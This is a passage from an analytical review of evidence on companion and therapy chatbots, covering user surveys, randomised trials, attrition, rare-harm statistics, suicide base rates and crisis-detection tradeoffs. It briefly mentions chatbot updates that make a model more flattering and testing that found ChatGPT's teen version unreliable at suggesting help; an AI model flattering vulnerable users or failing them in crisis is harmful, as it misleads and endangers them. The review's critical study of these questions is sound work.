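The study also had no control group, so each of the 30 was judging what they would have done without Replika. They can't know this, and they were recalling a crisis after it had passed, when it is natural to credit whatever they were doing at the time. Some might have turned to someone else, as the group was more likely than other participants to seek guidance from academic counsellors. The same problem affects the testimony of people who say that OpenAI's GPT-4o kept them alive.

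Even users who are right that Replika prevented a suicide attempt would probably have survived it, because most people do. If 10 of the 30 would have made an attempt and 1 in 20 such attempts would have been fatal (both numbers are invented), Replika would have averted half a death on average among about 1,000 users. A single death caused by the app among 1,000 similar users would outweigh that. Nobody has evidence of so high a death rate, but the survey couldn't have detected one because people who had died couldn't respond.

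The 3% could also be too low. Nobody asked participants about suicide, so others may have had the same experience and not mentioned it. But it is hard to say which part of the app helped. In 2021, Replika combined a language model with scripts by clinical psychologists, and it immediately referred anyone who used certain words about suicide to a crisis line. If the referral was what helped, a company could replace the model without losing the benefit.

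The 30 accounts are a good reason to run a study that could detect averted attempts, and a reason not to shut down a companion app suddenly, but they don't give a company a value for *B*.

### Users who stop answering

Surveying the same people twice lets researchers measure change without relying on participants' memory, and detect harms that take months to appear. The main difficulty is that some participants drop out between surveys (attrition), which distorts the results if they differ from those who stay.

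Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, recruited 1,182 US users of Character.AI through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. About a year later, 439 of them answered again. Most of the others had left Prolific. Heavy chatbot users were less likely to return than light users, and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return than those with lower wellbeing.

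Life satisfaction averaged 4.99 out of 7 among everyone in the first survey and 4.41 among those who came back for the second. Those who came back were less happy to begin with, which may explain some or all of the drop.

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for dropout with a method called the Heckman correction. They used each participant's answers to the first survey and number of completed Prolific tasks to estimate the chance that the participant would return, then added a term based on that estimate to their models of wellbeing. The correction works well for differences that the first survey recorded, but it can't reliably account for someone who left Prolific because of a breakdown that began after that survey.

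After these adjustments, heavy use at the start had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later. There was an indirect link, because people who used Character.AI more intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and more intensive use at that point was associated with lower wellbeing. The indirect link amounts to wellbeing 0.03 standard deviations lower for each additional standard deviation of initial use. Even if it were entirely causal, hardly anyone would notice an effect that small.

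The negative link between later use and later wellbeing may not be causal, because Zhang and colleagues measured both in the same survey. Someone who became unhappy in the spring may have turned to Character.AI in the summer. To check this, the researchers simulated what use might have been between the two surveys. The link stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to use at the start. The weakening is consistent with unhappiness driving some of the use, but doesn't prove it. The study also had no group of non-users, so it can't show whether Character.AI users would have been better off without it.

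### Comparing users with similar people

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared Replika users with other people using their Reddit posts. They identified Replika users by phrases such as "my Replika" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after each user's first post in a Replika forum. They did the same for people who posted about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants, and ordinary users of forums about films and cute animals.

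Replika users may have been lonelier than people in the control groups from the start. To try to account for this, Yuan and colleagues used matching. They estimated how likely each person was to be a Replika user from how often they posted, which words they used and how depressed, anxious or lonely they sounded beforehand. They then compared Replika users only with people who had a similar estimated likelihood. This left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each control group.

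They also used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the control group from the change among users. For example, if lonely posts rose from 2% to 3% among Replika users and from 2% to 2.4% among their matches, the estimate would be 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 percentage points. In the study, language that a classifier labelled lonely rose by 0.44 to 0.58 points relative to the control groups, and language labelled suicidal rose by 0.61 to 1.39 points.

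In the matched comparison, lonely language barely changed among Replika users (+0.03 on the study's measure) but fell by 0.30 to 0.47 in the three control groups, so most of the gap comes from the control groups sounding less lonely. Replika users' suicidal language rose by 0.12, more than their lonely language did, while it fell by 0.10 to 0.19 in the control groups.

Difference-in-differences assumes that Replika users would have improved as much as the others if they had never used the app. Yuan and colleagues checked that the groups had followed parallel trends beforehand, but matching may still have created part of the gap. A film fan who sounds as lonely as a typical Replika user may be having a bad year, and will probably sound less lonely the next year anyway, while a Replika user's loneliness may last longer. Matching also can't account for a bereavement that led someone both to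 use Replika and to despair.

The starting date is also doubtful, because people often use an app for months before they post about it, and some first post when something goes wrong. Yuan and colleagues' search began in January 2023, shortly before Replika distressed many of its users by removing erotic role-play, so some of the suicidal language may come from losing that feature rather than from using the app. The classifier could also have labelled a post as lonely when its author was saying that Replika had relieved their loneliness.

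These are serious weaknesses, but unlike the Replika survey, the study includes people who posted about the app and later gave it up, as long as they stayed on Reddit. It also doesn't rely on asking users whether the app helped them. The results show that the 30 students' accounts can't represent Replika users in general, but they aren't enough to estimate *H*.

### Falling scores without a control group

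The most favourable results over several months come from the therapy bot Ash. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 US adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety for up to 12 months. All participants used Ash, with no comparison group. Three of the five authors are current or former employees of Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. Of the other two, one holds advisor shares in the company and the other received a research grant from it.

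The average score on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire fell from 15.45 at the start to 10.21 at ten weeks and 9.41 at a year. Both drops from the starting score are clinically significant by the usual convention. But when the researchers grouped participants by how their depression, anxiety, social support and activity changed over time, they classed 57.2% as non-responders. The two results are compatible because a minority who improve a lot can pull down the average, and some non-responders may have improved a little.

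Participants had answered adverts and had to score at least 10 on a depression or anxiety questionnaire to qualify, so some would probably have recovered anyway. Hull and colleagues reply that the improvement was larger than both the usual placebo effect in trials of digital treatments and the usual rate of recovery without treatment, which makes it less likely that Ash had no effect. But those benchmarks come from other studies, so the pilot can't show how much of the five-point fall was due to Ash.

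Attrition affects the harm figures more than the benefit figures. At six weeks, 5 of the 217 people who answered had deteriorated on the PHQ-9. The rate for all 299 participants could range from 1.7%, if none of the 82 who didn't answer had deteriorated, to 29%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, and the researchers found no sign that sicker participants were more likely to skip surveys. But the sample included only people who had completed at least one follow-up, so it would have missed anyone who felt worse after one conversation and deleted the app.

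Hull and colleagues also excluded people with psychosis or active suicidal thoughts. This was reasonable for a pilot, but it means a company can't use the study to check whether severe harm is below the ceiling in a capped net rule.

Among non-responders, each standard deviation of heavier use over a two-week period went with a change in depression that was 0.82 points worse, while among those who improved, heavier use went with better scores. This isn't evidence that Ash harmed anyone, because feeling worse may have led some people to use it more, and the researchers had formed the groups from the scores. Still, hours of use are a poor measure of benefit, since the most engaged users of a therapy bot may include both those it helps most and those it isn't helping at all.

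### Satisfaction and isolation

Users' accounts and the follow-up studies differ most on isolation. In the Replika survey, about 23% of participants said the app had stimulated their relationships with other people, about 8% said it had displaced them, and the remaining 69% said neither. These answers suggest that Replika is more likely to encourage human relationships than to replace them.

In the Character.AI study, by contrast, people who used the chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person at follow-up, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Once Zhang and colleagues accounted for in-person contact, the remaining link between use and wellbeing was no longer significant. Participants still leaned towards agreeing that they would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared.

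Isolation can also be the reason for using a chatbot. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. They surveyed participants four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, and four surveys can show what came first better than two can. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported feeling lonelier on a single question about emotional isolation. People who felt less connected on a broader measure of social connection later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more didn't predict lower scores on that measure. This is fairly good evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots, and weaker evidence that chatbots then make them lonelier.

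A user can be satisfied with a chatbot while becoming more isolated. Yuan and colleagues interviewed 18 users of companion apps, including a young woman who said that Replika had taught her to think before making decisions and had changed her for the better. She also said that she no longer saw the need for friends, and that when she tried to spend more time with people, she usually ended up in bed, chatting with Replika. In a survey she would probably have sincerely called the app very helpful, since users can judge a conversation they have had much more easily than a friendship they didn't make because of it.

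People with the fewest friends may be the most vulnerable to harm from companion chatbots. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes an earlier study from the laboratory that ran the Character.AI follow-up. In that study, users with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower wellbeing. People with few friends would also find losing the companion hardest.

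Users of Ash, a therapy bot, reported less loneliness and more social support after ten weeks, and both improvements lasted a year, but this study also had no control group. A therapy bot may well affect isolation differently from a romantic companion, since Ash sometimes encourages people to contact friends or family, although it did so in only about 8% of the conversation segments that Hull and colleagues analysed.

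So a company making a release decision shouldn't count users' attachment to a model as a benefit without checking what has happened to the rest of their lives. Someone a chatbot has helped would probably be sorry to lose it, but so would someone who relies on it emotionally. To tell them apart, the company would need to know how much time users spent with other people both before and after they started using it. Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only in the second survey.

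## What randomised trials show about benefit

None of the follow-up studies of Ash, Replika and Character.AI could establish how users would have fared without the chatbot. A randomised trial can estimate this because it assigns people to the chatbot by chance. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar in other ways, such as how lonely or motivated people are, so any difference in their average scores at the end is probably due to the chatbot. Several trials have found that people given a chatbot become less depressed over a few weeks than people without one. The size of the difference depends heavily on what the group without the chatbot received instead.

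### Bots built for therapy

Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, tested Therabot on 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave the bot to 106 people and put 104 on a waiting list. Users got daily reminders for four weeks, then kept access without reminders for another four. According to Veeva's copy of the registry entry, *Chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*, the trial excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis.

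The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that after four weeks, the average score on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire had fallen by 6.13 points among Therabot users and by 2.63 points among people on the waiting list. Therabot's effect is the difference, 3.5 points. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reports a 51% reduction in symptoms among users with depression, but that figure includes improvement that would have happened without Therabot. By week eight, people on the waiting list had improved by 4.22 points, more than half of the users' 7.93.

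Anxiety also fell further among Therabot users, by 0.84 standard deviations at four weeks. By convention, 0.8 on this measure, Cohen's *d*, is a large effect. The estimate is imprecise, since the data are compatible with effects from 0.38 to about 1.3.

The largest of these trials tested Kai, a bot that people message through WhatsApp or iMessage. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks of Kai (336 students), group therapy (331) or a waiting list (328). On the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety scale that runs to 21, Kai users ended up scoring 2.15 points lower than students on the waiting list and 2.17 points lower than those in group therapy. They also scored 1.99 points lower than the waiting-list students on the PHQ-9, a depression scale. Symptoms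 of post-traumatic stress didn't differ between the groups.

Kai did better than group therapy, but up to 20 students shared each therapy group, and they ended up no less anxious than students on the waiting list. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Kai is better than a therapist. Shoshani also urges caution in HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*. She suggests that a weekly group may not have been enough for some students during a long period of national stress.

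The average scores support her explanation. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (2026), a second paper with the same trial registration, reports these scores and covers 977 students. Anxiety fell by 0.91 points among Kai users and rose by 1.16 among students on the waiting list, so more than half of the gap comes from the waiting-list students getting worse. This is still a benefit, because Kai users would probably have got worse too without the bot. But Kai might help students less in a calmer year.

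Independent replication is also desirable for three reasons. Dolan (2026) reports in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* that Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai's maker. The team registered the trial about a month after starting to collect data. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), lists substance use as a primary outcome, but neither paper includes it among the main outcomes.

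### Therapy bots against ChatGPT

A company that runs a general chatbot needs to know whether a specialised bot would do better, since the specialised bot might be safer. Two trials compared the two types directly, with different results.

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta (2026) assigned 147 adults to one of three groups for three weeks. One group had nine sessions with ChatMind, a bot that follows a short, solution-focused form of therapy. Another had nine conversations with ChatGPT, mostly on GPT-4o, about whatever was bothering them. The third only filled in questionnaires and agreed not to use a chatbot for psychological help. Depression fell 2.67 points more with ChatMind, and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT, than in the third group. Neither bot had a significant effect on anxiety, wellbeing or a second depression scale that also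 measures how far symptoms disrupt daily life.

The two bots differed by only 0.19 points, but this doesn't prove they are equally good, because the data are compatible with ChatMind being anywhere from 2.6 points better to 2.2 points worse. Kuta planned the trial to detect only very large effects. By the lower of the paper's two counts, 37% of participants missed the final survey, and people who liked AI at the start were more likely to stay. The trial also recruited partly through an app from ChatMind's parent company and excluded anyone in treatment for a psychiatric condition.

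In a larger trial, reported in *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026) assigned 501 Mandarin-speaking adults with at least mild depression or anxiety to one of four groups for 28 days: Nancy, which runs on a model tuned for counselling; ChatGPT; an educational e-book; or a waiting list. Depression scores fell by 2.13 points more with Nancy than with ChatGPT, and anxiety scores by 1.58 points more. Users rated the two chatbots about equally empathic, so a company that judged them by perceived empathy would have missed the difference in symptoms.

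This is some evidence against the view of Torous and his colleagues that specialised models have no meaningful advantage. It doesn't settle the matter, partly because the e-book group's results are puzzling. Depression scores were 5.81 points better with Nancy than with the e-book, but only 2.95 points better than on the waiting list. This implies that people with the e-book ended up nearly three points more depressed than people who got nothing. An e-book is unlikely to be that harmful. People who had hoped for a chatbot may have been disappointed, or those who stopped answering may have differed between groups. Positive and negative mood also didn't differ significantly between the groups, which is surprising if depression did.

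### What a waiting list does to the result

The table shows how much further the average PHQ-9 score fell with the chatbot than with the comparator in these trials. The 0.8 for ChatGPT is the difference between two of Zhu and colleagues' results.

| Chatbot | Compared with | Weeks | Extra fall in PHQ-9 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list | 4 | 3.5 |
| Nancy | Waiting list | 4 | 3.0 |
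| ChatMind | Questionnaires only | 3 | 2.7 |
| ChatGPT, in Kuta's trial | Questionnaires only | 3 | 2.5 |
| Nancy | ChatGPT | 4 | 2.1 |
| Kai | Waiting list | 12 | 2.0 |
| ChatGPT, in the Nancy trial | Waiting list | 4 | 0.8 |
| Kai | Group therapy | 12 | 0.7 (not significant) |
| ChatMind | ChatGPT | 3 | 0.2 (not significant) |

Researchers differ on how large a change must be to matter to a patient. Kuta uses about 3.3 points, other researchers use four, and Heinz and colleagues use five. Only Therabot's effect reaches even the lowest of these thresholds. However, the thresholds apply to one person's change rather than to a difference between group averages, and a small average effect can include large gains for some people.

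A waiting-list control group accounts for ordinary recovery, which the Ash study couldn't do. But participants still know whether they got the chatbot, and they score their own symptoms. After a month with a new app, someone may report feeling better because they expect to or because they want to please the researchers. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared a wellbeing app with a waiting list, and they concede that they can't rule out such effects.

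Being on a waiting list may also be worse than not being in a trial. People who expect to get an app in six weeks have a reason to put off looking for other help, and some will resent having to wait. If that makes their scores worse, the chatbot will seem more effective than it is.

Some of the effects that a waiting-list comparison fails to remove are real benefits. If a user feels better because she expects the chatbot to help, the company can count that in *B* as long as ordinary users would have the same expectation. It can't count improvement that participants report out of politeness to the researchers, or the effect of daily reminders that the released product won't send. A trial can separate these effects by giving the control group something equally engaging, such as a different chatbot.

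For people already waiting for therapy, the waiting list is the right comparator because it is their actual alternative. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a 12-week trial of the Wysa chatbot among patients of a London health trust who were waiting for talking therapy. Average depression scores changed by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. The trial was too small to rule out a benefit, since the researchers randomised 76 patients and lost 30 of them. They screened 2,161 people to find those 76, which suggests that most people on a waiting list differ from those who volunteer for a chatbot trial.

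### Loneliness and the choice of a chatbot

Trials of companion chatbots are rarer. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, on social health (a scale that covers belonging and satisfaction with relationships) or on how participants thought the daily task had affected their relationships.

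This is useful evidence against claims of large effects in either direction. But a trial with about 78 people per group will miss an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations more than half the time, and three weeks is a short time for friendships to end. The participants were also paid volunteers, whereas the people companion apps might harm most seek out the apps and use them for months.

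The trial also gives a reason to distrust users' own reports of benefit. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships, but their scores on the social health scale were no better.

Cachia and colleagues found an effect on loneliness. They gave 486 students at three US colleges either an app called Flourish or a place on a waiting list for six weeks. Loneliness fell in both groups, but slightly faster among those with the app. Depression and anxiety didn't change significantly. Flourish encourages students to do things with other people, such as complimenting someone, so the result may not apply to an app designed to be a companion. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it.

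OpenAI and researchers at the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known study of ChatGPT and isolation, which lasted 28 days. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) analyse the preferences of its 981 participants in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Participants talked with an AI for five minutes a day, with instructions to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Over the month, their preferences for discussing personal issues shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

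As Guingrich and Graziano note, this study had no control group. It can't show whether people would have been better off without ChatGPT, but it can compare kinds of conversation, which helps a company choose between designs. A changed preference is also only a sign of possible harm, because someone who would now rather tell a chatbot about a quarrel may still see her friends as often as before.

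Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which they asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or another participant, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After five minutes of text chat, only participants who had preferred the AI rated its support as better than a human's. But those who had preferred a person and were assigned the AI also became more willing to choose AI in future.

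This matters for the argument that chatbots help people who have no one else. Trials recruit people who are willing to use a chatbot, and many are enthusiastic about it. Someone who turns to a chatbot because she can't afford the therapist she wanted is more like the people in the experiments who didn't get their choice. She may benefit less than the trials suggest. However, the experiments measured only the quality of one conversation, and the human alternative was a stranger.

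### Heavier use is not a random assignment

Even in a randomised trial, a link between heavier chatbot use and greater improvement is a correlation, because researchers randomise who gets the chatbot but not how much participants use it. Yet they often report the link as though it were part of the trial's result.

In the Kai trial, students who sent more messages had larger falls in anxiety and depression, the opposite of the pattern among Ash users who didn't get better. But this may only mean that students who found the exercises helpful kept doing them. To find out whether more use helps or harms, researchers would have to randomly assign different amounts of use, for instance by capping daily messages for half the participants.

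The Kai trial's finding about loneliness is less affected by this problem because students reported how lonely they were before the trial began. Researchers can therefore compare lonely Kai users with lonely students on the waiting list. Shoshani and colleagues found that Kai reduced anxiety by 2.92 points among the loneliest students and by 1.14 among the least lonely. The loneliest students also wrote about twice as much to the bot as the least lonely. The researchers suggest that this extra use explains the larger benefit, but the evidence for that explanation is correlational.

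The result conflicts with the finding that companion-app users with few friends had lower wellbeing. Kai differs from those apps in that it sets exercises and prompts users to think about their relationships. The companion-app finding is also harder to interpret, because people with few friends who seek out such an app may already have been unhappier. The randomised comparison is the better evidence on the narrow question of whether a structured bot can relieve lonely people's anxiety over 12 weeks.

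### Whether the benefit lasts

*Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (ReachMD, 2026) reports that three months after the Kai programme ended, users still scored 2.08 points lower on anxiety and 1.79 points lower on depression than the waiting-list group, nearly all of the original effect. But only 629 of the 977 students in the second paper answered the last survey, so the result depends on the assumption that the missing students in each group fared alike.

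Dolan reports that Kai users also became less likely to say they intended to seek therapy. This saves an overstretched health service money if those users had recovered, but it delays their care if they still needed a therapist. A three-month follow-up is too short to show which happened, and most trials are even shorter.

Meta-analyses pool the results of many trials, so they normally give a better estimate than any single trial. Kuta describes two, from 2023 and 2024, that both found short-term reductions in depression. Only the 2024 analysis found that wellbeing improved. Most of the trials in the 2023 analysis tested bots that pick their replies from a stored set, and a 2025 analysis of trials in young people included only three with generative chatbots. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) add, in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health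 promotion*, that earlier reviews often mixed different kinds of bot and comparator. An average over scripted and generative bots, some tested against a waiting list and others against an active treatment, doesn't estimate *B* for any product a company might release.

### From the trial to the released product

Staff read every reply Therabot sent. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. The 3.5-point effect therefore reflects both Therabot and staff oversight. Nobody knows what would have happened in those 28 cases without the staff.

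The same arrangement would be hard to run for a general chatbot. The Therabot trial had 15 safety interventions among 106 users in eight weeks. At that rate, a million similar users would require about 140,000 interventions over the same period. Most users of a general chatbot are less ill than Therabot's participants, so the true number would be lower, but a company would still need a large clinical staff. According to Digital Health Insights, Heinz has said that no generative AI agent, including Therabot, is ready to work in mental health without supervision. Kai also had human backup. Licensed clinicians reviewed messages that software had flagged as suggesting acute distress, and they could contact the student.

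The 60 people in Kuta's ChatGPT group were the exception, because they had only ChatGPT's own safeguards. Their depression still fell more than the control group's, so the evidence of a short-term benefit doesn't come only from supervised bots. But they used a particular version of the model, between November 2024 and February 2025. A company can make a model warmer or more flattering in an update without changing its name, and the new version may help users more or less. Deciding whether to release an upgrade requires comparing the new model with the one it replaces, and none of these trials did that.

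### Why a trial cannot rule out rare harm

The Kai trial recorded no serious adverse events. Four of the 336 Kai users had a minor, temporary increase in distress, as did five of the 331 students in group therapy. The trial was too small to rule out rare harms from Kai.

If a trial finds no serious events among *n* users, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, by the usual 95% standard. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The rule holds because, if a chatbot causes a serious event in a share *p* of its users, the chance that none of *n* users has one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small, and it falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. For Kai, the upper limit is 3/336, or about 0.9%, which is about 9,000 serious events per million users.

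| Users with no event | Highest rate still compatible | Per million users |
|---|---|---|
| 104 (both chatbot groups in Kuta's trial) | 2.9% | 29,000 |
| 336 (Kai) | 0.9% | 9,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate for Kai may well be zero. But a company that applies a capped net rule with a ceiling of 100 severe events per million can't use the trial to show that Kai is under the ceiling. The same 336 users are enough to estimate an average change of two points in depression, so supporting a claim about benefit takes far fewer users than supporting one about severe harm.

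In a much larger trial, some participants will attempt suicide with or without a chatbot, so researchers have to compare rates between groups instead of looking for zero events. If 5 in 1,000 people would have a serious event without the chatbot and 6 in 1,000 with it (invented figures), a trial would need about 86,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That difference would mean 1,000 more serious events per million users.

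The rule of three's result also applies only to people like those who took part. The Kai trial excluded students with active suicidal thoughts, psychosis or bipolar disorder. A trial that adds a chatbot like ChatGPT to ordinary therapy, described in Veeva's registry entry *Therapy and tech study*, excludes anyone who has ever been in hospital for suicidality. Jaroszewski, Arcese and colleagues (2026) reviewed 212 trials of digital programmes based on cognitive behavioural therapy, a wider group than chatbots, in *Exclusion of Participants with Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*. Of these trials, 163 (77%) excluded people for suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and more than half of those 163 didn't report how many people they had turned away.

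The trials excluded people in danger for good reasons, but this removed the users a chatbot might harm most, as well as those whose lives it might save. The trials therefore can't confirm the Replika students' accounts of averted suicide attempts or rule out deaths. Once a chatbot is released, all the people the trials excluded can use it.

Jaroszewski and colleagues want researchers to screen for suicide risk with a dedicated questionnaire, repeat it during the trial, and set and justify the cutoff for exclusion in advance. This would let some people with suicidal thoughts take part safely. Even then, attempts and deaths would be too rare to compare between groups in a trial of a few hundred people, so researchers would have to rely on more common outcomes, such as changes in suicidal thoughts or whether someone contacted a crisis service.

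## Crisis conversations and what follows a referral

In a crisis conversation, the user shows signs of suicidal intent, psychosis or another emergency. Most trials excluded the people most likely to have these conversations, so the best evidence of how common the conversations are comes from usage records. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for ChatGPT from October of that year. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week by December 2026, and the last column of the table applies OpenAI's estimates to that number.

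| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week, if the share still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.8 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The user figure for suicide covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

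The shares may have changed since 2025. OpenAI warned that its estimates could shift materially as its methods and users changed. But NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used the 0.15% figure in August 2026.

A weekly share is also hard to convert into a yearly one. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are always the same people, to 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), if they are different people each week. Platformer compared OpenAI's estimates with a survey figure for 2024, when 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide. That comparison can't show whether ChatGPT users are better or worse off than other people, because OpenAI's figure covers what people of all ages told a chatbot in a week, while the survey covers a year of thoughts that young adults may have told nobody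 about.

These figures measure exposure rather than harm or benefit, and they rise with the number of users. ChatGPT gained about 200 million weekly users in two months, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. If the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning stays at 0.15%, that growth raises the weekly count by about 300,000 people, even if neither the model's behavior nor anyone's mental health changes.

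### False alarms and missed cases

OpenAI describes a tradeoff between precision, the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe conversations that the system flags. To catch more unsafe conversations, the system has to accept more false alarms. OpenAI's post doesn't give either number for its system.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports results for a crisis classifier on Koko, an app where people post about stressful situations and other users reply. On more than 10,000 posts labelled by trained people, the classifier found 64% of the posts that showed a possible crisis and wrongly flagged about 2% of the posts that didn't. Of all the posts it flagged, 90% were flagged correctly.

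The 90% figure looks good because roughly one in five of the test posts involved a crisis. Suppose a classifier with the same error rates checked a million ChatGPT users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) were in crisis. It would find 960 of them, miss 540 and wrongly flag about 20,000 other people. Fewer than 1 in 20 of the flagged users would be in crisis.

OpenAI's system must raise far fewer false alarms than that, since its estimate for the whole group is only 0.15% of users. But even if it wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, that would be 500 people per million, a third of the 1,500 it counts. A stricter detection setting would lower the reported prevalence and a looser one would raise it, so a company comparing two models has to use the same setting for both.

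Asking people whether they are in crisis doesn't reliably identify false alarms. About 18% of the users flagged on Koko said that the app had misclassified them. Yet 41% of those who said this and later answered a follow-up question reported using a crisis service in the meantime.

How readily a company should flag a conversation depends on what it does with the flag. Showing a helpline number to someone who is writing a crime novel does little harm, but alerting that person's mother does a good deal more. A company can reasonably show the number on weak evidence of a crisis and require stronger evidence before alerting a relative.

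### How many users would die anyway

OpenAI's estimates don't cover deaths, but a rough calculation shows how many to expect if ChatGPT had no effect on suicide. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, the latest year with data, according to The Star's *One in 100 deaths worldwide linked to suicide* (2025). That is about 14,000 a week. ChatGPT's weekly users are about 14.5% of the world's 8.3 billion people, so the expected number of deaths among them is:

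14,000 × 0.145 ≈ 2,000 a week

If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' suicide rate by 5%, about 100 more or 100 fewer of them would die each week. That is only one death a week for every 12 million users, but about 5,000 deaths a year. Nobody could tell from the published figures which was happening. A hundred deaths a week is about 0.7% of suicides worldwide, too small a change to stand out in WHO's estimates, and OpenAI has no regular way of learning that a user has died.

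A net fall of 5% could also mean that ChatGPT prevents 200 deaths a week and causes 100, in which case a capped net rule might still forbid the release.

The calculation relies on crude assumptions, chiefly that ChatGPT users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else. Young children rarely use ChatGPT and rarely die by suicide, which suggests that 2,000 is too low. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* reports that 73% of suicides in 2021 were in low- and middle-income countries, and ChatGPT's users may be spread across countries quite differently. People in despair may use chatbots more than others do, or they may stop using them. The death rate is also five years older than the user count.

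The 5% is an average over all users, including those who never mention their feelings to ChatGPT. If only half of the 2,000 had talked to it about suicide, ChatGPT would have to change the number of deaths in that half by 10% to make the same difference of 100.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar calculation in a September 2025 interview with Tucker Carlson (The Singju Post, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s Interview on Tucker Carlson Show*, 2025). He started with 15,000 suicides a week, said that about 10% of the world was talking to ChatGPT, and concluded that about 1,500 people a week were talking to it and still killing themselves, "assuming this is right". The 1,500 is a similarly crude estimate, not a count from OpenAI's records. His starting figure was slightly high. Roytburg (2025), in *I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched*, compared it with WHO's total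 of about 720,000 a year, or just under 14,000 a week.

Altman added that these people "probably talked about it" and that OpenAI probably hadn't saved their lives. The first claim doesn't follow from his numbers, which would be the same if none of the 1,500 had discussed suicide with ChatGPT. The second is true by definition, since they died. We also can't use the 1,500 figure to judge how ChatGPT performs in a crisis, because it leaves out everyone who was in danger and survived. In the same interview, Altman said he hears all day about lives ChatGPT has saved, but those stories have the same weaknesses as the Replika students' accounts.

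### From a helpline number to a changed outcome

A referral can prevent a death only if the system detects a sign of danger, the chatbot shows a helpline, the user makes contact, someone at the helpline helps, and that help changes what the user does next.

Companies mostly test the first two steps. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm. Because the users were simulated, the test can't show whether a referral leads to a call. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* describes a less favourable outside test. The non-profit Common Sense Media set up more than a dozen accounts on ChatGPT's version for teenagers and found that it didn't reliably suggest a helpline or professional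 help. Alerts to parents often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that the testers may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, but Common Sense Media said it had linked some of the accounts for long enough and still got no timely alerts. OpenAI's objection could explain the missing alerts, but not obviously the failure to suggest help reliably.

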